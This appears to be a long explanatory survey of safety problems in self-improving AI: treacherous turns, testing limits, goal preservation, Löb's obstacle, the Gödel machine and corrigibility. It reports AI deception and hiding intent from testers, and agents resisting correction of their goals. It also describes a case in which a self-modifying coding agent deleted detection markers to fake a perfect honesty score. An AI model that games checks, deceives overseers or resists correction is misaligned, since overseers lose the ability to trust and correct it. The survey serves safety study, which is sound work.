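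Danaher compares that answer to one in the philosophy of religion. One argument against God's existence uses the example of a deer that dies slowly in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. The deer's suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that humans know too little to infer that the suffering is pointless, because God may have a reason beyond anyone's understanding. Similarly, Bostrom argues that people cannot infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems safe, because it may be following a long-term plan they cannot understand.

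Danaher is sympathetic to worries about AI, but he thinks this argument has a troubling implication. If no amount of good behaviour could count as evidence that an AI is safe, then a dangerous AI might already exist and be concealing itself. One could take that as a sign that the argument is flawed, or as a further reason not to build such systems. Either way, he wants clearer standards for claims about what a superintelligence could do and how likely it is to do it.

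Yudkowsky replies that observing short-term behaviour is only one kind of evidence. Suppose someone promises to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. You can't reassure yourself on Tuesday by asking him for five-dollar bills, because a con man would be just as likely as an honest man to hand them over. This kind of doubt doesn't lead to doubting everything, because it is easy to explain why a con man would be generous on Tuesday, and much harder to explain what good a child's malaria does.

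Behavioural tests cannot distinguish a safe agent from a dangerous one that mimics it perfectly. Suppose developers think an agent is 80 per cent likely to be safe, 10 per cent likely to be dangerous but clumsy at hiding it, and 10 per cent likely to be dangerous and a perfect mimic. A clumsy agent fails half the tests, while safe agents and mimics pass them all. After 20 clean tests, the developers can practically rule out a clumsy agent, and the probability that theirs is safe rises to 89 per cent. More tests would leave it there. But suppose they can also inspect the agent's internal reasoning, using a method that detects nine in ten mimics and never flags a safe agent. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability rises to almost 99 per cent.

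So evidence that a mimic would find hard to fake could offer some reassurance. Developers can also look for evidence that an agent is capable of a treacherous turn, which requires it to want something its operators would oppose, realise that they could stop it, and control its own behaviour well enough to wait. If the agent clearly can't do one of these, its good behaviour is stronger evidence that it can be trusted. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models can do them. But the figure of nine mimics in ten came from a particular level of capability, and developers can't assume that the same inspection will work on a successor that is better at concealment.

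### Testing and repairing at each level

The most developed alternative to the strict standard comes from Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental reason for AI to stop at human level and think a runaway feedback loop is plausible, but they conclude that their approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems". They prepare for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale and defer the rest. The most capable system they plan for matches or beats 99 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

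They assume what they call approximate continuity, which means that general capability rises fairly smoothly with the computing power, data and research effort that go into it. This does not limit how quickly capability rises from month to month. If AI systems do ten times as much research, capability may rise much faster over time and still be on trend relative to effort. If capability does rise this way, developers could test their safety methods on each system, then find and correct mistaken assumptions before building a much stronger system.

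Shah and colleagues do not require perfect forecasts. They can accept a sudden improvement if it doesn't take a model straight from incapable to reliable, because the worst harms require long plans in which every step works. Surprises must also be rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and confined to narrow abilities so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

Developers who can't predict where a process will end may still be able to predict its next step, which is a serious challenge to the strict standard. Capability also seems to have grown fairly steadily by broad measures, though less steadily in single abilities.

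However, behaviour can change abruptly even when capability grows smoothly. In the example of the treacherous turn, the agent's chance of success could rise by one percentage point per model, and its behaviour would still change all at once when that chance passed 60 percent. Testing each model in turn would reveal nothing until then, when repair might no longer be possible. Gradual growth helps most with faults that can be detected while they are still small.

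Testing also takes time. If a thorough test takes six weeks and the company builds a new generation every three weeks, it will be two generations further on when it gets the results, unless it waits. Shah and colleagues answer that AI will have to do more of the safety work, so that the effort spent on checking grows along with that spent on building. But they acknowledge that this requires an AI that is already aligned. Monitoring and access controls might stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they would not make it try its best to align its successor, and sabotage might be hard to detect in new research.

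Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the general problem as a difference:

G = C_AI − C_control

C_AI measures the relevant capabilities of AI systems, and C_control measures the ability of people and institutions to understand, limit and interrupt those systems. G is C_AI minus C_control, so it rises when C_AI grows faster. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a rise in G alone does not mean control has become inadequate. On an invented scale, if C_AI went from 10 to 20 while C_control went from 30 to 35, G would rise from −20 to −15, and control would still be well ahead. No agreed scale exists, so developers have to judge whether they can still stop the particular things their agent might do.

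That judgement is harder if the next system is fundamentally different from the current one. Conitzer describes three possible outcomes if self-improvement takes off: a much more powerful version of present AI, AI that also runs factories and robots, or AI whose concepts people do not share. He isn't sure anyone has thought much about which is most likely.

He also doubts that people could make up for missing concepts by checking predictions. An alien with no feel for ordinary mechanics might correctly predict the result of every experiment in a school physics course and never think of the wheel. Similarly, engineers might confirm everything an AI told them about a device without realising what someone could do with it. Extrapolating a few steps ahead works only as long as people test for the right things.

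### A standard nobody can yet meet

A developer could accept all of this and still object that the strict standard is useless, because nobody knows how to build an agent that is safe at any level of intelligence. A company that waited for a perfect design might be overtaken by one that didn't. Shah and colleagues favour methods that developers can quickly add to current training, because powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and it is unclear whether approaches that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees would be ready in time.

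A standard can be correct even if nobody can meet it. If builders don't know how to make a tower stand above ten storeys, they stop at ten. Similarly, developers should not let an agent's capability exceed the level at which they have good reason to think it safe, unless its safety does not depend on its capability. This rule is weaker than requiring every agent to meet the strict standard, and it follows more directly from the premises. A company could comply by capping its agent's capability, but it would have to measure that capability reliably and stop at the cap, and both are difficult when the agent edits itself.

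Meeting the standard may also make an agent less useful. Suppose a design whose safety did not depend on the agent's capability would remove the 5 per cent risk of irreparable damage over ten generations, but make the agent a fifth less useful. A company might reasonably refuse that trade if the damage were the loss of a large contract, but the trade would be well worth making if the damage were the death of everyone. The same design could therefore be excessive for a system that books flights and necessary for one that trains its successors. Relying on safety margins has drawbacks too. Shah and colleagues note that the margins must widen as progress becomes less predictable, and that in the extreme case adequate protection would be impractical.

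Developers can also meet the standard in part. If an agent's safety depends on six assumptions about what it can't do, and developers find an easy way to remove two, they can do so before they know how to remove the other four. The agent will then be safe in more of the cases that nobody foresaw.

### Keeping people in the loop

Developers could limit how capable AI becomes by not letting it improve itself without people. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, propose building AI systems that are specifically good at doing research with humans. These systems would help people choose problems, design experiments and work out why something failed. Developers would create tests and training data for these skills, as they already do for programming.

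Weston and Foerster argue that AI research done by people and AI together would be both faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement. It should be faster because people and AI are good at different things, and earlier breakthroughs took human researchers much effort and many dead ends. It should be safer because people could steer the work at each step. Their position paper reports no experiment comparing the two approaches. If autonomous research turned out to be faster, companies would have to choose between speed and safety.

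They also expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas and eventually become a superintelligence that can improve itself. Co-improvement would then delay the problem, although the delay could be valuable if people used it to learn how to make such a system safe. Co-improvement does not ensure that people will keep understanding what they approve. Suppose an AI proposes a thousand changes a day, only one of which matters, and its human colleagues have time to examine ten. If they choose at random, they have a 1 per cent chance of even looking at the one that matters.

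In a related proposal, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects AI research to become automated through many specialised systems, each providing a service such as designing or testing software. Together they would recursively improve AI technology without any one system rewriting itself, so he thinks self-modifying agents would lose most of their practical value. People could guide and monitor the process from outside the main research loop without approving every step, so their oversight need not slow it down.

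If Drexler is right, some of the reasons for the strict standard weaken. A service that translates documents has no obvious reason to deceive the people who monitor it. But he acknowledges that these arrangements would reduce but not solve the problem of controlling general agents, and that the same services could help someone build a dangerous agent. People would also be relying on the services to stay narrow as they improved, another assumption that has to hold at higher capability levels.

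### Whether safety could make things worse

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that AI could destroy humanity but argue that safety measures may increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because it would help her climb higher and she would then fall from a height that kills her instead of one that breaks a few bones.

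The argument against AI safety measures has four premises: a serious failure will certainly happen; the more powerful AI is at the first such failure, the worse we should expect things to be; safety measures raise the expected power of AI at that failure; and people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising scalpels doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels.

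The philosophers consider several replies. One is that safety might improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety requires extremely fine control while doing damage does not, and that even if safety and danger were evenly matched, danger would sometimes get ahead. Another reply is to limit the damage when a failure comes. The philosophers don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, but they worry that some would change the timing of the failure. Suppose the damage is the square of the AI's power. A failure at power 20 does 400 units of damage. If failure is instead equally likely at power 10 and at power 30, the average power is still 20, but the average damage is 500 units because the later failure is so much worse.

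Cappelen and colleagues also consider whether we could learn from the first failure. They argue that repeating the climb doesn't help if safety makes each climb worse, but they admit that they have no conclusive argument against anyone who thinks one severe failure would end all climbing permanently.

Much depends on whether failure is certain. On the same invented scale, suppose that without a safety measure AI fails at power 10 and does 100 units of damage. With the measure, it has a probability q of never failing, and otherwise it fails at power 30 and does 900 units. The expected damage with the measure is 900(1 − q), which is below 100 only if q is greater than eight-ninths. On these figures, a measure that only postpones failure is harmful, and so is one with an even chance of preventing it. A measure that works nine times in ten is slightly better than none, since it lowers the expected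 damage from 100 units to 90.

This gives some support to the strict standard. A safeguard that works up to a certain capability level and then fails is like chalk, because it prevents the minor accidents that might have made people stop. An agent that stays harmless as it becomes more capable, or halts when a task is beyond its abilities, is more like a climber who can come down. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the cliff could be a good idea, because a climber could grab them on the way down. Their argument is a reason to ask how powerful any safeguard will let an AI become, and whether the safeguard will still work at that point.

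### Why two developers may both proceed

Even a developer who accepts the standard may not follow it if a rival is about to start self-improvement anyway. Conitzer models this as a game in which each of two developers chooses whether to proceed. A developer who proceeds gains a benefit of 1 but creates a risk, with expected damage r to each developer, including itself.

Suppose first that the risks add up, so each developer loses 2r if both proceed. Whatever the rival does, a developer gains 1 and loses an extra r by proceeding, so each proceeds if r is less than 1. But if both proceed, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is less than the 0 each would get if neither proceeded when r is more than a half. When r is between a half and 1, the game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both developers proceed even though both would be better off if neither did.

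Now suppose the danger is shared. Self-improvement either destroys everything, no matter who starts it, or is harmless, so a second attempt adds no risk. The table gives one developer's payoff.

| | Risks add up, r = 3/4 | Risks add up, r = 3/2 | Shared risk, r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither proceeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this developer proceeds | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival proceeds | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
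| Both proceed | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |

With a shared risk of 3/2, a developer with no rival would not proceed. If there is a rival who holds back, the developer does best to hold back too. But if the rival proceeds, the damage will happen anyway, so the developer may as well proceed and get the benefit. It is therefore stable for both to hold back and also for both to proceed. Conitzer compares the two developers to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if either lights one, the whole house may burn. Each might keep lighting candles because the other does. He suggests that they could drift into this from habit, if they had always burned tiny candles and one day the shop had only huge ones.

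He thinks they ought to be able to agree to stop. But the developers may also disagree about r. If one believes r is 1/4, that developer will proceed whatever the other does. In the shared-risk game, the other will then do better by proceeding too, even if it believes r is 3/2.

The model can also include a safer design, which lets a developer remove its own contribution to the risk by giving up part of the benefit, c. If the risks add up, this is worthwhile whenever c is less than r, even if the rival is reckless. If the risk is shared and the rival proceeds without the safer design, the developer gives up c without reducing the risk.

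## Keeping goals intact when an agent rewrites itself

A developer who gives up part of the benefit for a safer design, as in Conitzer's game, could lose that safety the first time the agent rewrites itself. The rewritten agent, or the successor it builds, might have a slightly different objective. After enough such changes, people would learn little about the running agent from the design they inspected.

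An agent that chooses among possible changes by asking which best serves its present objective will usually reject a change to that objective. Similarly, a father would refuse a pill that would make him blissfully happy but indifferent to his children. He would have no regrets after taking it, but he has to decide while he still cares about them. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions pursue them too.

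### Whose objective judges the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument and shows that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. In the paper's model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other can replace the agent's policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) or its utility function (the formula that scores how well things are going) for the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time. No real agent has that much freedom, but an agent that keeps its goals under these conditions should also keep them when it has fewer options.

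Their example is an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its designers want it to think about chess, but the interface has a bug. If the agent types a certain command, it replaces its own utility function with one that gives full marks whatever happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 100 games left and scores a point for each win. It would win 60 games if it kept trying and 10 if it stopped caring. Three kinds of agent would value the command differently:

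| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Behaviour it predicts | Value of carrying on | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have by then | as now | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | its present one | as now | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | its present one | that of its changed self | 60 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score and may be hard to stop. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that changing itself will change what it does later, so it is indifferent to the command and might damage its own circuits by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its later self would play carelessly. That would be a loss by its present standard, so it doesn't type the command.

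Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its own utility function, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by that function in the situations that actually arise. Hibbard had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent would not choose to alter its utility function, but he assumed that it would modify itself only for a definite gain. The newer theorem holds even if the agent breaks ties at random. Designers don't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless changes such as speeding up its code.

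The theorem does not cover everything the agent might tamper with. The realistic chess agent would keep its utility function but might still alter the chess program to receive the reward for winning without having won.

### Preserving a mistake

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, which they assume captures what people want. If it doesn't, preserving the goal preserves the error too. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent whose objective is to produce smiles would keep that objective through every rewrite and get better at achieving it each time.

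A realistic agent would also resist designers who tried to correct its utility function. Building an agent that starts out uncertain about its values and learns them from people does not by itself solve the problem. If learning works by changing the utility function, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself into one that no longer learns, since its later values would lead it away from what it values now. Designing agents that accept correction, and whose successors do too, is a separate problem. An agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because each time it tries a worse-looking action to learn about the world, it expects to lose a little.

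Unlike most safety properties, goal preservation should get stronger as an agent becomes more capable, because the agent can better predict how a change to itself would affect its objective. A less capable agent may damage its objective without noticing. Stronger goal preservation is good if the objective is right, but a capable agent could also defend a wrong one, so developers have a strong reason to get the objective right, or make it correctable, before the agent can do so.

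But the theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly how each change will affect its later behaviour. A real agent would have to work that out, which is the hardest part of the job.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed that an agent should change itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. His machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs, and it may rewrite both. It also has axioms that describe how its hardware works, what its initial code is, what its designers know about its surroundings, and how to calculate its utility.

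The proof searcher generates pairs, each made up of a program that would rewrite the machine and an attempted proof about that program. It keeps going until it proves a statement of this form:

utility of running the rewrite now > utility of leaving the code as it is

The machine then runs the rewrite, which can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that this procedure does not get stuck with the first small improvement it finds, provided that the axioms are consistent. If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. If waiting for one were worth more, the machine could not prove that it should switch now. It also does not have to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a frequently used routine is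 worth the moment it takes to make the change.

Finding the proofs can take extremely long. The searcher tries many short programs that generate proofs and gives more time to the shorter ones. If there are two possible instructions at each point, a program of 50 instructions gets 1/2⁵⁰ of the time, or about one part in a quadrillion. In the worst case, a program that needs one second of running time to find the proof would take tens of millions of years to finish. Schmidhuber calls this search optimal in a technical sense, because the factor of a quadrillion does not grow with the difficulty of the theorem. The machine may also find a way to speed up its own search, but it must first prove that the change would help.

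The machine has to pass over some good changes because it can't prove that they help. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, and says that humans can't do much either where no proof exists. But engineers often improve programs without proofs, by trying a change and seeing whether it helps.

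The guarantee also covers only the world that the axioms describe, and axioms can be consistent but false. If they leave out a way for the machine to affect its surroundings, the machine may correctly prove that a rewrite is beneficial and still do damage when it runs the rewritten code.

### Trusting a successor that is smarter

If a rewrite makes the agent much more intelligent, the proof has to cover actions that the old version could not have thought of. The old version is uncertain about its successor's actions in the same way that Deep Blue's programmers were uncertain about its moves. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent has to reason about its successor in general terms, because it can't check what the successor would do in every situation. They call this Vingean reflection.

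Soares and Fallenstein begin with formal proof because an agent that keeps rewriting itself needs very high confidence in each rewrite, as small risks add up over many of them. People already use formal logic for software such as autopilots, where failures have severe consequences. Soares and Fallenstein accept that a practical agent would do most of its thinking without proofs, but they expect it might still use something like proofs for dangerous changes to itself.

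Researchers call this the problem of tiling agents, after tiles that repeat across a floor. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent and a successor that both have them will never remove them. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains trust as the ability to prove that any conclusions later agents reach will be true.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that tries to establish such trust by logic runs into a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal theory, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. Suppose agent A takes an action only if T proves it safe. A is considering whether to build agent B, which follows the same rule with the same theory but can find much longer proofs.

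1. A can't predict what B will do. It knows only that whenever B takes an action, T proves that the action is safe.
2. Before it builds B, A has to establish that B's actions really will be safe.
3. It therefore needs the principle that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe.
4. A does its reasoning in T, so T itself would have to prove this principle.
5. Löb's theorem states that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ, where φ is any statement.

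So A can vouch for one of B's actions in this way only if T already proves that action safe. A would have to find each of those proofs itself, which defeats the purpose of building B to find proofs A can't.

Löb's theorem prevents A from proving that its own reasoning is sound, so A can't justify trusting B by arguing that B reasons the same way. This is true even if T is in fact sound. A mathematician can be confident that ordinary arithmetic proves only truths, and can build a calculator on that basis, but T can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

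The theorem has a short proof. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Using a method of Gödel's, one can construct a statement S that is equivalent in T to "if T proves S, then φ". The following argument can then be carried out inside T. If T proves S, then it proves "if T proves S, then φ". It can also check its own proof of S, so it proves "T proves S". T therefore proves φ, and by the original assumption φ is true. This establishes "if T proves S, then φ", which is equivalent to S. So T proves S, and because it can check that proof, it also proves "T proves S" and therefore φ.

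The proof works for any statement φ. If T could prove the trust principle for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 = 1. Such a theory is therefore inconsistent, and an agent that uses it can prove any action safe, including catastrophic ones.

*Working through a small tiling result* uses a more everyday example. A bot counts as good if it takes some chocolate and approves only good successors. If its theory could certify such bots by relying on its own later proofs, one could substitute a bot that refuses the chocolate, and Löb's theorem would lead to a contradiction.

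The obstacle could also affect a Gödel machine. A rewrite may install a new proof searcher that will make further rewrites based on its own proofs. To show that installing it is beneficial, the old machine may need to establish that the new searcher's proofs are reliable, including those not yet found. A proof in favour of one change also covers all the later changes that follow from it. Schmidhuber presents this as a strength of his design, but it also makes such a proof hard to obtain.

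### A chain of weaker theories

The simplest way around the obstacle relies on the fact that a stronger theory can justify trust in a weaker one. T₀ is an ordinary theory. T₁ is T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the same principle about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because no theory in the sequence includes the principle about itself.

An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, because it can infer that any action T₉ proves to be safe is safe. That successor can approve one that uses T₈, and so on. The eleventh agent in the line uses T₀ and can't approve any successor by this method, even an exact copy of itself.

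Each generation therefore gives up one level of trust. The designers have to decide at the start how many rewrites there will be, and an agent that rewrote itself every hour would use up 8,760 levels in a year. Successors also have less powerful logic than their makers, so an agent that thinks faster and knows more about the world will still be unable to prove some things its predecessor could. Combining all the numbered theories into a single theory that justifies trust in each of them only delays the point at which the levels run out, because the agent still has to choose a particular level for its successor, perhaps the millionth, and each later rewrite uses up one more.

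Designers could also avoid the problem by keeping part of the agent fixed. A reader who commented on *Seeking Collaborators* would prefer research that assumes a fixed top level in the learning algorithm. The AI under that level could still become very powerful, and it might be easier to show that it would have the desired properties. However, the top level can't improve, so this approach doesn't cover an AI that redesigns itself completely.

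*Working through a small tiling result* proposes proving something about what happens whenever there is a new successor, so that each one is checked as it arrives. It suggests that the mistake is to ask for a short proof that all future proofs, however long, will be trustworthy. Similarly, a careful employer doesn't need to certify in advance everyone the company will ever hire, as long as she interviews each candidate properly.

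### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that assigns probabilities to statements can trust itself partially, an option that a formal theory doesn't offer.

A statement might be true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 50 per cent. If the agent gives it 40 per cent, the statement is true and the agent should have given it nearly 100. If the agent gives it 60 per cent, the statement is false and the agent should have given it nearly zero. In their 2013 work on probabilistic reflection, Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that an idealised reasoner can avoid this problem by giving the statement exactly 50 per cent, while remaining unsure whether its own figure is exactly 50 or slightly below. Such a reasoner can know its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. If it gives some other statement 70 per cent, for example, it can be certain that the figure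 lies between 69.9 and 70.1.

This makes self-knowledge possible where exact logic rules it out, but it does not produce an agent that can safely approve its successors. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the obstacles from formal logic carry over directly to early probabilistic systems. An agent can also trust its successors too much. For example, an agent might have the goal that somebody eventually presses a button. Every day it builds a successor, confident that the successor will either press the button or leave the job to another trustworthy agent. Each agent in the line reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

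Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others published in 2016, describes how a reasoner with limited computing power can improve its probabilities for mathematical statements as it thinks longer. The probabilities act as prices in a market where simple trading programs bet on which statements will turn out to be provable. A logical inductor sets prices so that none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader that could detect a persistent pattern of errors in the prices could keep profiting from it, so such patterns have to disappear.

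The inductor therefore comes to trust its later self. Roughly, if it learns that it will give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent after thinking for longer, it should already give it about 90 per cent. It doesn't need to know how its later self will reach that view, which is the kind of trust that Vingean reflection calls for. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and nobody can say in general how long that is. It also covers beliefs rather than objectives, so an agent might assign reasonable probabilities to its successor's actions and still have the wrong objective.

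Other people's reasoning is harder to trust than one's own. *Abram Demski*, a mentor page from the AI safety research programme MATS, describes a project that uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, and studies when either should trust the other. Related work examines how well an agent must foresee its later choices. In the set-up of *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an error of size ε in the agent's knowledge of what its later self would find best carries through to the result without growing, so changing itself could look better than not changing by up to ε. This apparent advantage disappears only if the agent's error shrinks to zero as it learns.

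This work is still some way from an agent that anyone could build. But it has made the problem precise and shown that an agent can't gain unlimited trust in its successors simply by reasoning more carefully in the same system.

### Keeping whatever scores well

People who build self-improving systems have mostly worked without proofs. Zhang and colleagues sorted current systems by the layer they modify and found that builders relied on statistical checks instead, and often on external tests. They also proved that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement.

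The best-known example is the system described in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI. They argue that proofs are impractical because the value of a change depends on the details. For instance, a new testing tool might look helpful to a coding agent but confuse the model that has to use it. Their system therefore makes the change first and measures the result.

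The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and scaffolding code. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own test performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system then tests the copy on 10 programming tasks, and tests the more promising copies on further tasks, up to 200. The new agent joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

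Keeping weaker agents was useful. The best agent's line of descent included two changes that lowered the score, at rounds 4 and 56. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, a single bad change held back every later version. When they let agents evolve but had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon tapered off. This is some evidence of feedback, in which agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents.

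After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, did not change, so all the gains came from the scaffolding code, such as a tool that edits individual lines instead of overwriting whole files, and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. The improvements also helped with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent scored 19 per cent and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

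Zhang, Hu and colleagues then gave the system a different goal, which was to avoid faking tool use. When the model had a lot of text to handle, it sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the code add markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool, and they scored each agent on how well it avoided faking results. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two changes in its line of descent, but it had removed the markers despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector therefore found nothing wrong, even though the model could still fake its results.

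The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. They caught this case by reading the changes, which was possible because the archive consisted of short edits to readable code. This might not work for a successor whose edits people can't follow.

Requiring a proof instead of relying on trial and error would not have prevented this. If a Gödel machine's utility function were the detector's score, removing the markers would be an improvement by that function, and the machine might well be able to prove it. Proof only protects an agent against mistakes about what a change will do, so it doesn't help when the score itself is wrong.

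Trial has a further weakness, because it can easily miss rare faults. If a change made an agent do something harmful in one task in a thousand, there would be about an 82 per cent chance that it did nothing harmful in a 200-task test. The changed agent could then pass the fault on to its descendants. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out some of what people want, the loop could amplify the problem over successive generations. (Researchers have begun to measure how safety drifts over rounds of improvement.)

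High scores may not even identify the agents that are best at self-improvement. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's performance on coding tests and its potential to improve itself. They propose judging an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes their method as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. The method would help developers find more capable lineages, but it does not measure what goals those lineages pursue.

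In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not edit the procedure that maintained the archive and chose the parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, as making the self-modification procedure itself editable. That brings them closer to Schmidhuber's fully self-rewriting machine, but without his requirement of proof.

### What verification could guarantee

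Developers could combine the two approaches by letting an AI system propose any change and accepting only the changes that come with a proof of safety. Whether this would work for today's systems depends on what anyone can prove about a neural network.

Formal verification proves that a program has a stated property for every input in some range, including inputs nobody tested. For neural networks, the property is usually a claim about numbers, such as that the network will still classify a picture of a stop sign correctly if no pixel changes by more than a certain amount.

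A very small network shows how this works. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, and this output:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose the developers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. A quick method bounds each unit separately. The first unit is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 1, which is true but too weak to prove the claim. An exact method accounts for which units are on. When x is at most 0.5, the second unit is off and y equals x. Above 0.5, both are on and y is always 0.5. So y never exceeds 0.5, which proves that it stays below 0.6.

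Two units have four combinations of on and off, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the computation they need grows exponentially with the size of the network. The quick method works on much larger networks, but its bounds tend to get looser with each layer.

Even with unlimited computing power, we would still have to specify what to prove. Soares and Fallenstein compare a "smart" military drone with an artificial general running a whole war. Existing techniques might verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, because people can write those rules in terms of what the drone detects and does. The general would have far more freedom and could devise strategies that nobody anticipated. No one knows how to write "do not harm people" as a rule about a network's inputs and outputs, because the same output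 might be a harmless email in one situation and an order to fire in another.

A proof about harm would therefore need a formal description of the world as well as of the network. The guarantee would not cover anything the description omits, just as the proof about the 20-character password program did not cover how long the program took to answer. A more capable agent has more ways to use what the description omits. Even a perfect proof about the network would guarantee safety at any capability level only if the world matched the description.

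Narrower guarantees may be achievable. Developers could try to prove that an agent's code has no access to certain files, or can't use more than a fixed amount of computing time. They could also require every successor to come with its own proof, and check it with a small program that the agent can't alter. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the checker could be much less intelligent than the agent. It would not run into Löb's theorem, because it only has to confirm each step of the proof, without assuming that the successor's reasoning is sound in general. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention something similar, an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it.

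Such a checker could have stopped the agent that removed the markers. It would only have needed to compare files to verify that the code for adding markers was the same in every version. But the researchers wanted an agent that never invents test results, and an agent could leave the markers alone and still fool the detector in another way. To rule that out, they would have to define honest reporting precisely enough for a machine to check it.

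## Agents that accept correction and limit their own optimisation

Developers who can't define honest reporting precisely enough for a machine to check will probably get other parts of an agent's objective wrong too. An agent that keeps its objective through every rewrite would keep those mistakes. Several designs start from the assumption that the objective has faults. Some give the agent no reason to stop people from fixing them, while others limit how hard it pursues the objective in the meantime.

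### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to let its operators correct, retrain or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions for it. The agent must:

- tolerate its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably help
- not manipulate or deceive them
- repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the fault
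- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it rewrites itself and builds other systems, so that any agent it creates is corrigible too.

Adding a penalty for each kind of bad behaviour doesn't remove an agent's reasons for behaving badly. An agent with a reason to deceive its programmers would look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues draw a comparison with a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

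"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. In its model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores the agent's normal work, and another, U_S, rewards it for shutting down. The problem is to combine them so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, has no reason to prevent or cause a press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal work.

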